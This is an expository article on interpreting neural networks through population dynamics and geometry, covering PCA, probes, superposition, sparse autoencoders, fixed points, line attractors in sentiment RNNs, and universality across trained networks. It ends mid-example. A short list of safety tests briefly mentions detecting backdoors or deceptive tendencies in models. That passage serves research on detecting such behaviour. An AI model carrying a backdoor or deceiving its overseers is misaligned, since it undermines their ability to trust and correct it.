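# Understanding neural networks through their dynamics and geometry instead of discrete features and circuits

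## What do these methods look at, and what do they try to do without?

Dynamical and geometric methods try to explain a neural network, whether a brain or a computer program, through the joint activity of many of its units. They come from computational neuroscience. Physiologists long studied neurons one at a time, asking which stimulus made each one fire. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, describe how this changed as laboratories became able to record large populations together. Many neurons respond to several variables at once (mixed selectivity), so listing what each neuron responds to does little to explain how the population solves a task. Researchers therefore began to study how the activity of the whole population changes over time and what shape it has.

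Artificial networks raise the same difficulty but are easier to study, since a researcher can read every unit exactly, repeat an experiment and change any activation. The best-known programme that uses this access is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to break a network into parts that each have a function a person can name. Researchers who use population methods try to do without a list of such parts, or at least not to start from one.

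### Activity as a point in space

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes on the result, its activation. A common function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the weights. For any one input, the activations of a layer with *n* units are *n* numbers, which together specify a point in the layer's activation space (neuroscientists say "neural state space"). This space has one axis per unit. A thousand photographs, given as inputs, produce a cloud of a thousand points.

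In a recurrent network the point moves. Such a network reads its input step by step and carries a vector of activity, the hidden state *h*, from each step to the next:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here x(t) is the input at step *t* and F is the update rule learned in training. A network that counts clicks, for instance, must keep the running total somewhere in *h*, because only *h* carries over from one step to the next. F is the same at every step, so it makes sense to ask where applying it repeatedly leads.

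The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, works differently. It splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every layer then reads from that vector, computes something and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After L layers it is simply

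r = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_L

where *e* is the token's starting vector and each *o* is what one layer added. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual axes have no special standing: one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Each layer has its own weights, so there is no single F here as there is in a recurrent network. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, nevertheless treat the stream as a state that evolves from layer to layer.

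A cloud of points in a thousand dimensions can't be drawn directly, so the standard approach is to reduce it with principal component analysis (PCA). If a swarm of flies in a room forms a flattened cigar tilted towards one corner, the first principal component is the cigar's long axis, the direction in which the flies spread out most. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, here the cigar's width, and the third is its thickness. To compute the components, the analyst subtracts the average point, forms the covariance matrix of the units and finds its eigenvectors. The eigenvalue of each eigenvector is the variance along it. If two or three components account for nearly all the variance, a flat drawing of the cloud loses little.

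PCA finds only straight axes. Chung and Abbott consider a population of neurons whose responses depend on two properties of the stimulus. The responses lie on a two-dimensional surface, but the surface may bend through many more dimensions, and PCA finds the larger flat space that contains it. Finding the surface itself takes a nonlinear method. Variance also doesn't measure how much a direction matters to the output, since a direction in which activity hardly varies can still determine it.

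Unlike PCA, a linear probe needs labels, so the researcher chooses a variable in advance. She collects a layer's activations *h* on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for one label and negative for the other. If the probe also works on new examples, the variable can be read from that layer with a single weighted sum, but the network may not use that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses to be confirmed by intervening on the network. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in a survey of what neuroscience can offer the study of AI systems, repeat a warning from their own field that decoding shows what a computation produces but doesn't explain how it does so.

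### Features, superposition and circuits

Population methods are an alternative to an approach that, according to He and colleagues, rests on three assumptions: features are the basic unit of analysis, the network's weights connect features into circuits, and the same features and circuits appear in different models. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge in an image or the language of a passage, but researchers have not agreed on a definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and deliberately did not commit to any of them.

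The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. Concepts combine by addition, and the length of each contribution gives the intensity of the concept. Much of the idea's appeal came from early word embeddings, where the relation between a country and its capital corresponded to a direction.

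A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. In superposition, the proposed solution, the network uses directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between features. For example, suppose five features share a plane, with directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, measuring the activity along each direction gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each measurement and setting negative results to zero, as a ReLU does, leaves only feature 1, at 0.69. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, each measures only 0.19 and is set to zero, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, measures 0.62 and stays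 above the threshold. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that any given feature is absent from most inputs, so such errors are rare.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested this by training small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover it. With five features and two numbers, a network that often saw many features at once kept the two most important and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When the features were sparse, the network stored more of them than it had dimensions, which linear versions without the ReLU never did.

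If real networks work this way, the features have to be unmixed, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list *z* in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds *h* as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by the entries of *z*. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and too many active entries. Researchers then try to name each entry by looking at the inputs that switch it on. The method is in some ways the reverse of PCA, as He and colleagues point out, because it looks for more directions than the layer has units. The reconstructions are far from perfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only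 as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A dictionary of single directions also leaves out how the directions lie relative to one another, and it may handle curved structure badly.

Features alone only list what a model represents. A circuit is the set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. To find one, researchers might run the model on a prompt asking for the capital of France, but replace one component's activation with the value it had when the prompt asked about Italy. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about the country. Repeating this across the network isolates a subgraph, which researchers judge by how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour and whether it includes unnecessary parts or omits important ones. Sharkey and colleagues note that a circuit can match the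 model well on average over a task but poorly on individual inputs, a weakness that matters for safety.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts as directions, from a strong one, that they represent every concept this way. The successes of probes, sparse autoencoders and steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output) support the weak version. Experiments have shown that the strong version is false for at least some models. It still matters because an ambitious safety plan, which Elhage and others have called "enumerative safety", relies on something like it. If everything a network does broke down into features that people could recognise, they could list all the features and check that none had to do with, say, making biological weapons.

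Two leading laboratories have since moved away from trying to decompose networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Superposition is also disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it was the wrong explanation for the muddled neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier used in much early work. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,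 Part 2*, make a related case for language models, in which each neuron in the layers they studied adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If they are right, sparse autoencoders may often be unnecessary, but the style of explanation would barely change, because it would still describe a network in terms of named parts, in this case legible neurons.

That style resembles a symbolic program to a limited extent, because its parts are separate, the network reuses them across many inputs, and people can name them. But features come in degrees and interfere with one another, and the hypothesis posits no explicit grammar for combining them. Calling the population methods "non-symbolic" therefore means only that the basic terms of their explanations are paths, shapes and distances. It implies nothing about whether the network contains symbols. The two kinds of explanation also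 overlap. A principal component is a direction too, and once somebody notices that it tracks sentence length and labels it that way, it looks a lot like a feature.

### Three questions about a population

Dynamical methods look at how a network's activity changes over time. *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* describes each neuron as one degree of freedom of a dynamical system, and a computation as the way that system evolves under its inputs. The analyst looks for fixed points, which are states that the dynamics leave unchanged, and then examines the Jacobian there, the matrix of partial derivatives that determines whether a small disturbance dies out or grows. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) traces the use of this procedure on trained recurrent networks to work by Sussillo and Barak. An analyst might find, for example, that a network remembers a choice by settling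 into one of two stable states. This explanation can hold even when no single neuron's responses can be interpreted.

Geometric methods instead study the shape of the activity. The dog pictures in a data set produce one cloud of points and the cat pictures another. If a flat boundary can separate the clouds, a later layer can tell dogs from cats with one weighted sum. How easily the clouds can be separated depends on how wide they are, how many dimensions they fill and how they lie relative to each other. Researchers call these clouds manifolds. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, like the surface of a globe, and Chung and Abbott acknowledge that noisy and sparsely sampled neural data often don't meet this definition. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) also distinguishes subspaces defined only by an analyst's procedure from manifolds whose geometry or topology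 is reproducible.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how alike two systems are. For example, 200 recorded monkey neurons and a layer of 4,000 artificial units have no axes in common, so an analyst cannot compare their responses point by point. Instead, the analyst shows both systems the same 100 images, computes the distance between each system's responses to every pair of images, and correlates the two resulting tables of 4,950 distances. The tables agree if both systems place images of two dogs close together and images of a dog and a lorry far apart, and so on for the other pairs, whatever the individual units are doing.

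Researchers disagree about whether descriptions of a network's dynamics and geometry explain its behaviour on their own or summarise an explanation that still has to come from its units and connections.

### Four tests of safety-relevant understanding

Sharkey and colleagues count knowledge of a network's mechanisms as understanding if it lets people predict the network's behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. One can draw four tests from the goals they list, and these apply equally to a dictionary of features and to a plot of trajectories.

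- Anticipating failure on new inputs. From measurements on familiar data, the method should indicate where or how badly the network will go wrong on unfamiliar data. It also has to do this better than cheaper indicators, such as ordinary test accuracy.
- Detecting a particular hidden property, for example a backdoor (a planted trigger that switches on bad behaviour) or a tendency to deceive. A mere correlate may be good enough here, provided that it holds up on models and inputs other than those used to find it.
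- Changing behaviour predictably. An intervention that alters the output is a start. To pass, researchers must say beforehand what will change, and the rest of the model's behaviour should stay as it was.
- Supporting a claim that nothing dangerous was missed. This is a claim about absence, so it requires an account that is complete, at least for the kind of danger in question. A sparse autoencoder with a large reconstruction error falls short of that, and so does a plot of three principal components, which leaves out all the other dimensions by design.

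## How do fixed points and line attractors explain a recurrent network?

A fixed point is a hidden state that a recurrent network would stay in if its input stopped. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed that a network's fixed points and its behaviour near them often reveal how it performs its task. Training determines what the network must do but leaves open how it does it, and they wanted to recover the method.

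### Finding the fixed points

A fixed point h* satisfies F(h*, 0) = h*, where F is the update rule and 0 stands for the absence of input. With hundreds of units and a nonlinear F, nobody can solve this equation by hand, so the researcher turns it into a search. She defines

q(h) = (1/N) |h − F(h, 0)|²

where N is the number of units. This is the squared distance that the state would move in one step, averaged over the units. It is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state moves slowly. The search then has four steps.

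1. Run the trained network on ordinary inputs, record the states it passes through, and pick a random sample of them as starting points.
2. From each starting point, adjust h (leaving the weights alone) until q is as small as it will go.
3. Keep the end points at which q is close to zero.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each of these and find its eigenvalues.

Minimising q finds both stable and unstable fixed points. Running the network without input would be easier, but it would find only the stable ones, because the state drifts away from the others. Starting the search from states the network visits keeps it close to the region that matters for the task.

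The third step also includes points that are only nearly fixed. A common cut-off is q < 10⁻⁸, so a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per step. Sussillo and Barak argued that these slow points deserve the same attention as true fixed points. Few tasks require infinite memory, so a state that hardly moves during the task is good enough. In a noisy network, the two are also indistinguishable. Some slow points are remnants of fixed points that disappeared when the network's parameters changed. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) reserves the word "ghost" for slow points that attract nearby states along every direction except the slow one, and so funnel activity into one slow channel.

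In the fourth step, the researcher replaces the network with a linear approximation near a fixed point. A small displacement Δh from that point becomes roughly J Δh after one step, J²Δh after two, and so on, where J is the Jacobian. The eigenvectors of J are the directions that J stretches or shrinks without turning. After k steps, a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is |λ|ᵏ times its original size, so it dies out if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. A fixed point is stable, and so an attractor, if every eigenvalue is below 1 in size. If some are below and some above, it is a saddle, and the state moves toward it along some directions and away from it along others. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state spiral.

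The eigenvalue also gives the length of the network's memory. Setting |λ|ᵏ equal to e^(−k/τ) gives the time constant

τ = |1 / ln|λ||

For a stable direction, this is the number of steps after which about 37 per cent of a displacement remains.

### From one unit to three bits

The smallest example has a single unit:

h(t+1) = tanh(w · h(t))

tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The Jacobian is now one number, the slope of the curve, which equals w(1 − h*²) at a fixed point.

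With w = 0.5 the only fixed point is 0, and the slope there is 0.5. A unit that starts at 0.8 passes through 0.38, 0.19 and 0.09 on its way to zero. Its time constant is about 1.4 steps, so its starting value soon has little effect on its state.

With w = 1.5, zero is still a fixed point, but the slope there is 1.5, so nearby states move away from it. There are now two stable fixed points, near +0.859 and −0.859, each with a slope of about 0.39. From 0.1 the unit goes to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.32, and after ten steps it reaches 0.853. From −0.1 it approaches the negative point in the same way. The unit therefore keeps the sign of its starting value indefinitely but loses the size, so it stores one bit. An input can change the bit. If the unit is at +0.859 and a pulse of −1 enters the sum inside the tanh for one step, the state falls to 0.28 and then returns to +0.859. A pulse of −2 takes it to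 −0.61, and it settles at −0.859. The unstable point at zero is the boundary between the two outcomes.

Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement in a network of 1,000 units that they had trained to store three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a brief pulse of +1 or −1. The matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse and ignore the other two inputs. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits. Of the rest, 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check that the network switched memories by way of the saddles, Sussillo and Barak took one transition and increased the input pulse in small steps. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle, and once the pulse was large enough, the state crossed to the other memory. The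 layout came from training and was less tidy than a designed one would be, with more than one saddle between some pairs of memories.

Fixed points can be informative even when the state never comes near them. Sussillo and Barak also trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. With that input on, they found a fixed point in the middle of each loop the state traced. Each fixed point had two unstable eigenvalues, a complex pair whose imaginary part matched the frequency of the wave. These fixed points did not exist without the input, so the choice of input during the search matters.

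When the input keeps changing, the fixed points move too. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) applied the method to the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates its state over a series of internal steps, and found that the state follows a moving attractor about one step behind. Untrained copies of the network also had only stable fixed points, so the stability came from the architecture and was not evidence of learning.

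### Storing a quantity on a line

Many tasks require a network to accumulate evidence, and for this it has to store a quantity that can take any value in a range. A single unit without the tanh could do it perfectly:

h(t+1) = h(t) + x(t)

When the input x is zero, the unit holds its running total, so every state is a fixed point and the eigenvalue is exactly 1. In a larger network, a line attractor is a curve of fixed points. The eigenvalue is close to 1 along the curve and well below 1 in all other directions, so the state returns to the curve after a disturbance.

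An eigenvalue must be very close to 1 to preserve a signal over many steps. After 175 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.999 preserves about 84 per cent of a signal, whereas 0.99 preserves about 17 per cent and 0.9 almost none. The corresponding time constants are about 1,000, 100 and 9.5 steps.

The direction in which a network stores a quantity usually differs from the direction in which an input must push in order to be stored. Suppose two units follow these rules when there is no input:

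h₁(t+1) = h₁(t) + 0.5 h₂(t)
h₂(t+1) = 0.5 h₂(t)

Every state with h₂ = 0 is fixed, so the line attractor is the h₁ axis. If an input pushes the state from the origin to (0, 1), at right angles to the line, the state then moves to (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (0.875, 0.125), and ends at (1, 0). The network has stored the full size of the push. A push from the origin to (1, −1) also shifts h₁ by 1 at first, but the state then moves through (0.5, −0.5) and (0.25, −0.25) back to the origin, so the network stores nothing. The network retains the sum of the push's two components. The right eigenvector r for the eigenvalue 1 is (1, 0), which is the direction of storage. The left eigenvector ℓ is (1, 1), and its dot product with an input gives the amount stored.

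Neuroscientists call ℓ the selection vector, and a well-known account uses it to explain how a brain might attend to one thing and ignore another. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained macaques to judge either the colour or the motion of the same noisy display, depending on the context. According to Neuroscience News, colour and motion signals converged in the same circuit of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The researchers then trained a recurrent network on the task and analysed its fixed points. The network had a line attractor for each context, and the context cue changed the selection vector. When motion was relevant, the motion input had a large dot product with the vector and the colour input had almost none, so colour disturbed the state briefly but had no lasting effect. Other networks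 trained on this task have consistently learned two such lines, although *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes some that solve the task without them.

The explanation is much less certain for the monkeys. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two kinds of linear model to the animals' recorded activity, one in which context changed the recurrent dynamics and one in which it slightly changed the inputs before they arrived. Both fitted equally well. This uncertainty doesn't arise in an artificial network, because the researcher has F and can compute ℓ directly.

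### Sentiment as a position on a line

Researchers had invented or simplified all the tasks described so far. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to natural language. The networks read a review one token at a time, then classified it as favourable or unfavourable. This task was a long-standing benchmark, and recurrent networks were then commonly used for it. Language models have since moved to transformers, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) counts this work among the analyses that set the pattern for studying them.

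The researchers trained a plain ("vanilla") recurrent network and three gated ones, the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate network. Gates are learned switches that control how much of the old state carries over. Each architecture was trained on three data sets: film reviews from IMDB, business reviews from Yelp and single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Plotted unit by unit, the activity of a trained LSTM looked too complicated to interpret. But when the researchers applied PCA to the states it visited during 1,000 Yelp reviews, the first two or three components accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance. In an untrained network, the activity spread over many more dimensions. In a plot of the trained network's first two components, the state began near the middle and moved towards one end as the network read favourable words and towards the other as it read unfavourable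 ones.

The network's behaviour looked like a line attractor, which led to four predictions. The fixed points should lie along a curve aligned with the readout, the weighted sum that turns the final state into a classification. Each fixed point should be stable, with one eigenvalue close to 1. Favourable and unfavourable words should push the state in opposite directions along the curve, and the network should retain the resulting movement.

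The search found about 500 fixed points in each architecture, and they lay along a curve. When the researchers started the LSTM from a random state it had visited and gave it no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps, so the LSTM is rarely far from a fixed point. The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens, the next two had time constants of around 100, and the rest were faster. The average Yelp review had about 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from the first sentence to the last.

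To find out what a word does, they used a second Jacobian, J_inp, which gives the immediate effect of the input on the state. In the linear approximation, a word with vector x contributes

λ₁ᵏ · r₁ · (ℓ₁ · J_inp x)

to the state k steps later, if one counts only the slowest direction. The term in brackets is a single number, the part of the word's push that the selection vector picks out. It was large for favourable words, large with the opposite sign for unfavourable ones and near zero for neutral ones, all along the line. The right eigenvector r₁ pointed along the curve of fixed points, as predicted. Since λ₁ is close to 1, it makes little difference when the word occurs. Most of what the network does, then, is to keep a count of good words minus bad ones.

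Over a single step, the linear approximation missed the true next state by about 10 per cent. The errors accumulated over many steps, and a linearised version of the whole LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. Yet a linear model trained from scratch came within about 3 percentage points of the LSTM's accuracy. A linear system can therefore perform the task almost as well, but this linearisation is reliable only locally. On a much simpler task, Sussillo and Barak had more success following a network over longer stretches by switching to a new linear system whenever the state came closest to a different slow point.

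The same mechanism appeared in every combination of architecture and data set except the vanilla network on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

The line attractor also could not explain all of the networks' accuracy. It accounts for how they count good and bad words, but such a count ignores word order. A bag-of-words classifier, which only does this kind of counting, scored 93.4 per cent on Yelp, while the gated networks scored between 95.1 and 95.8 per cent. The researchers guessed that the difference came from phrases such as "not bad".

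### What "not" does to the state

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied why recurrent networks are more accurate than a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. When they shuffled the words of each review, the accuracy of their best network, a GRU, fell by about 4 points, close to the level of the bag-of-words model, so the network was using word order.

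They then trained networks on a toy language in which one word doubled the value of the next word and another reversed the sign of the next four. The good and bad words moved the state along the line, as before. The two modifiers pushed it off the line, to places where the input Jacobian was different, so the same word had a different effect. The state stayed off the line for exactly as long as the modifier applied, which was one step for the doubling word and four for the reversing word.

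This suggested a way to find modifiers in real English. For each of the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp reviews, the researchers measured how much J_inp changed after the network had read that word. The words with large changes included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as less obvious ones such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning". ("Zero" makes sense because reviewers write "zero stars".) A plane captured 96.2 per cent of the variance in the displacements these words caused, with negations and intensifiers in different parts of it. The state returned to the line with time constants averaging 2.6 tokens in one direction of the plane and 4.3 in the other, which agrees with linguists' estimates that a negation affects only the next few words.

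The plane did not appear in the usual plot of the network's activity along its first two principal components, because the state rarely goes there and never stays long.

The best evidence that the plane matters comes from an intervention. At every step, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of the hidden state that lay in the plane. They predicted that this would disrupt the effect of modifiers but leave the count of good and bad words intact, and it did. On a small scale, this meets the standard of changing a network's behaviour in a predicted way.

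They also found, unexpectedly, that the network's trained initial state lay far from the line, in a position that acted like the word "extremely", so the first words of a review counted for more. When they removed the part of the initial state that lay in the plane, the network got 68 more test reviews wrong, a loss of 0.17 percentage points. Removing the part that lay in a random plane instead made no difference. The effect is tiny, but a list of what individual units respond to would be unlikely to reveal it.

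Finally, they used what they had learned to extend the bag-of-words model, adding modifiers whose influence fades over a few words and extra weight for the beginning and end of a review. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU's 95.84. This is a stronger test of the explanation than a good fit to the hidden states, because the effects it describes had to raise accuracy on their own in a model that people can read.

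### More than two answers

Deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable requires one running total. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts news articles into three topics. Its states filled a flat triangle with one topic at each corner, although they had expected it to keep three totals. Words like "football" moved the state towards the sports corner, while most words hardly moved it. Between such movements, a triangle of approximate fixed points held the state in place.

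Only the relative scores determine which class wins. If sport, politics and business score 5, 3 and 1, adding 10 to each leaves the winner unchanged, so one of the three dimensions is unnecessary. In general, N mutually exclusive classes give a simplex of N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Aitken and colleagues checked this with artificial data for up to ten classes, and in each case N − 1 dimensions contained more than 95 per cent of the variance.

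Other kinds of label produced other shapes. When a text can carry several labels at once, the network has to make a separate decision for each. With two emotion labels, the fixed points of a network trained on artificial data formed a square. With star ratings from one to five, they formed a plane. One dimension of the plane roughly tracked how favourable a word was and the other how strong it was, so a single "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor". A word such as "okay" counted as positive evidence for three stars.

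The researchers could predict these dimensions from the training data alone. They counted how often each word occurs in each class, then used latent semantic analysis to find how many dimensions are needed to capture most of the structure in the table of counts. For star ratings, they found two, the same as in the trained networks. This is a success for the approach, but it also shows that the shape depends partly on the data. The shape also depends on the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. A strong penalty can reduce the number of dimensions, and a weak one can increase it.

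Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, found exceptions to this rule when they trained small recurrent networks to recognise what a user wants from a voice assistant, such as a weather forecast or a song. Their data set, SNIPS, has seven intents, so the rule implies that the states should fill six dimensions. Many networks used only four or five without losing accuracy, and the number depended on the type of network and the sizes of its layers. The networks they analysed had three to five stable fixed points, fewer than one per intent, with saddles in between.

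The final states nevertheless formed seven clear clusters, each aligned with the readout weights for its intent. A request like "Play twenties on Groove Shark" is only a few words long, so the network presumably answers before its state settles. If so, the clusters explain the answers, but it is still unclear what the fixed points contribute. The 2024 paper left their role for future work.

In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the same three researchers studied a network trained on ATIS, a collection of enquiries about air travel in which nearly 74 per cent of the sentences share one intent, asking about flights. The network classified 93.7 per cent of sentences correctly across 16 intents, but it did badly on most of the rare ones. The researchers separated two possible causes. The network might fail to bring sentences with the same intent together in one region,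 or the readout weights might not point towards that region. For "meal", which had six training examples, both problems occurred, and the network classified none of the test sentences correctly. Questions about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct cluster, but the readout was badly aligned with it, and the network classified only two of the eight correctly. Enquiries about aircraft overlapped with other intents, yet the network classified most of them correctly because the readout pointed accurately at their centre.

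These failures look the same in an ordinary accuracy score, but they might call for different repairs. The evidence is thin, though, because several of the rare intents had fewer than ten test sentences, and one had a single sentence. The researchers also computed the geometric measures from the labelled test data, so they were diagnosing errors they could already see.

### Where words and readouts come in

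The analysis of the sentiment networks explains how they keep a running total, how long the total lasts, why most activity fades within a few words, and why "not" affects the next phrase but not the rest of the review. These explanations follow from F, its derivatives and the states that the networks visit, so they don't require deciding what individual units respond to or building a dictionary of features.

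Interpreting these dynamics requires knowing what the input words mean. To show that favourable and unfavourable words push the state in opposite directions, the researchers took lists of such words from a separate classifier trained on labelled reviews. They could instead have ranked the network's whole vocabulary by ℓ₁ · J_inp x, but a person would still have had to read the ranking and notice that one end consisted of praise. Similarly, the second dimension of the star-rating networks is called "intensity" because of the words that move the state along it. The direction in which "delicious" pushes the state depends on the word vectors and input weights that the network learned, which the fixed-point analysis takes as given.

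The other entry point is the readout. A line of fixed points can store any quantity, and this one records sentiment because the readout weights run along it. If the weights were perpendicular to the line, the network could keep a perfect count without it affecting the prediction. The ATIS network had a milder form of this problem with flight numbers.

An eigenvalue of 0.999 summarises the joint effect of all the recurrent weights, and the analysis also doesn't show which connections or gates in an LSTM produce it. Finding them would require tracing the computation through the network's components, much as circuit researchers do. Once someone labels r₁ "sentiment", it looks as much like a feature as a labelled principal component does.

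## Do dynamical accounts hold across networks, and do they carry over to transformers?

The recurrent networks trained to judge reviews nearly all learned a line attractor, whatever their architecture or data set. If networks trained for the same task usually share their dynamics, researchers can learn something about the rest by analyzing one, instead of having to analyze each separately. Transformers raise a further problem, because it isn't obvious what should count as a step in time.

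### The same fixed points in thousands of networks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered four architectures, two activation functions (ReLU and tanh), three sizes, four strengths of regularisation and 30 random starts. Two tasks were the three-bit memory and the sine-wave generator that Sussillo and Barak had used. In the third, adapted from the monkey experiment, the network had to add up one of two noisy inputs, indicated by a cue.

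To compare the networks' geometry, the researchers gave them all the same inputs and measured how closely a linear transformation could align the resulting states. The networks fell into groups by architecture and by activation function. To compare the arrangement of fixed points, they drew a graph of each network's fixed points. In the memory task, they started the network 100 times just beside each fixed point, recorded where it ended up, and used how often it reached each fixed point as the strength of the connection between the two. The groups largely disappeared by this measure. Networks of every architecture stored the eight possible memories at eight stable fixed points, with saddles leading from one to another.

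The sine-wave networks were also similar to one another. Each had one fixed point per input frequency, and the arrangement of these points did not vary systematically with architecture or activation function. The networks trained on the adding task were less similar. They all learned approximate line attractors, but the arrangement of their fixed points differed by activation function. A vanilla network stored its total along a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, whereas the gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over several directions.

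The networks agree partly because the measure is coarse. A graph of fixed points leaves out distances and angles, so two networks can have the same graph and very different geometry. The comparison also required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the others, which made up fewer than 10 per cent in the memory task. The discarded networks are the ones most likely to have learned a different solution.

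### Other solutions to the same tasks

A task might force networks to use these fixed points, or ordinary training might just favour them. Qian and Pehlevan tested these two possibilities in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. They trained 40 ordinary networks per task, with different random starts and scales of initial weights, and these consistently learned the familiar solutions. They then trained a new network with a penalty that was larger the better a linear transformation of its activity could predict an ordinary network's activity. The penalty excluded the part of the activity that drives the output, since any two networks that give correct answers must share that part. They trained one more network with a penalty for resembling either the ordinary network or the first penalised one.

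The penalised networks learned the tasks without using stable fixed points or slow lines as memories. On the adding task, their activity oscillated, and the two contexts differed more in the shape of the path than in its location. On the three-bit task, one network had no fixed points that held its outputs steady. The other had a fixed point for each of the eight memories, but all eight were unstable. Qian and Pehlevan also used a task that required remembering an angle during a delay. Ordinary networks hold the angle on a ring of fixed points, in effect a line attractor whose ends meet. In one of the penalised networks, the state rotated throughout the delay, but the states for different angles stayed in the same order.

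Ordinary networks generally did better under the conditions used in training. With heavy noise, however, one of the penalised networks did moderately better on the adding and three-bit tasks. Another did much better at remembering angles when heavy noise was combined with a long delay, but much worse when the delay was short. These differences confirm that the penalised networks' solutions were not just the ordinary one in another form. They also mean that two networks can perform similarly in training but fail under different conditions because their dynamics differ.

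Qian and Pehlevan found only two alternatives per task, in a single architecture, and had to search for them deliberately. Others have found varied solutions without such a penalty. Qian and Pehlevan cite several examples, including work on "solution degeneracy" by Ann Huang and colleagues (2025), in which changing ordinary training settings was enough to produce qualitatively different solutions. But they also cite Pagan and colleagues, who trained a large population of networks on a context-dependent decision and found that the networks occupied only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with neural recordings. Shared fixed points are thus common among networks trained in the usual way on simple tasks, but the tasks don't require them, so researchers still have to examine a particular network to learn how it works.

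### What a search for fixed points can miss

The usual search for fixed points starts from states that the network visits on ordinary inputs, so it can miss a fixed point that none of those states leads to, with no sign in the results that one is missing. For example, a network might have a memory state that it enters only after a rare input.

Whether a point counts as fixed also depends on the threshold. The usual threshold lets a typical unit drift by up to 0.0001 per step. This drift can add up to only 0.01 over 100 steps, which hardly matters, but to 1 over 10,000 steps, which is half the range of a tanh unit. A slow point that works as a memory in a short task could therefore fail in a longer one.

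The analysis also holds the input constant. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the pulses and the noise to zero when they looked for fixed points, so their results describe what a network does when nothing new arrives. A single unit is enough to show what this leaves out:

h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + x(t)

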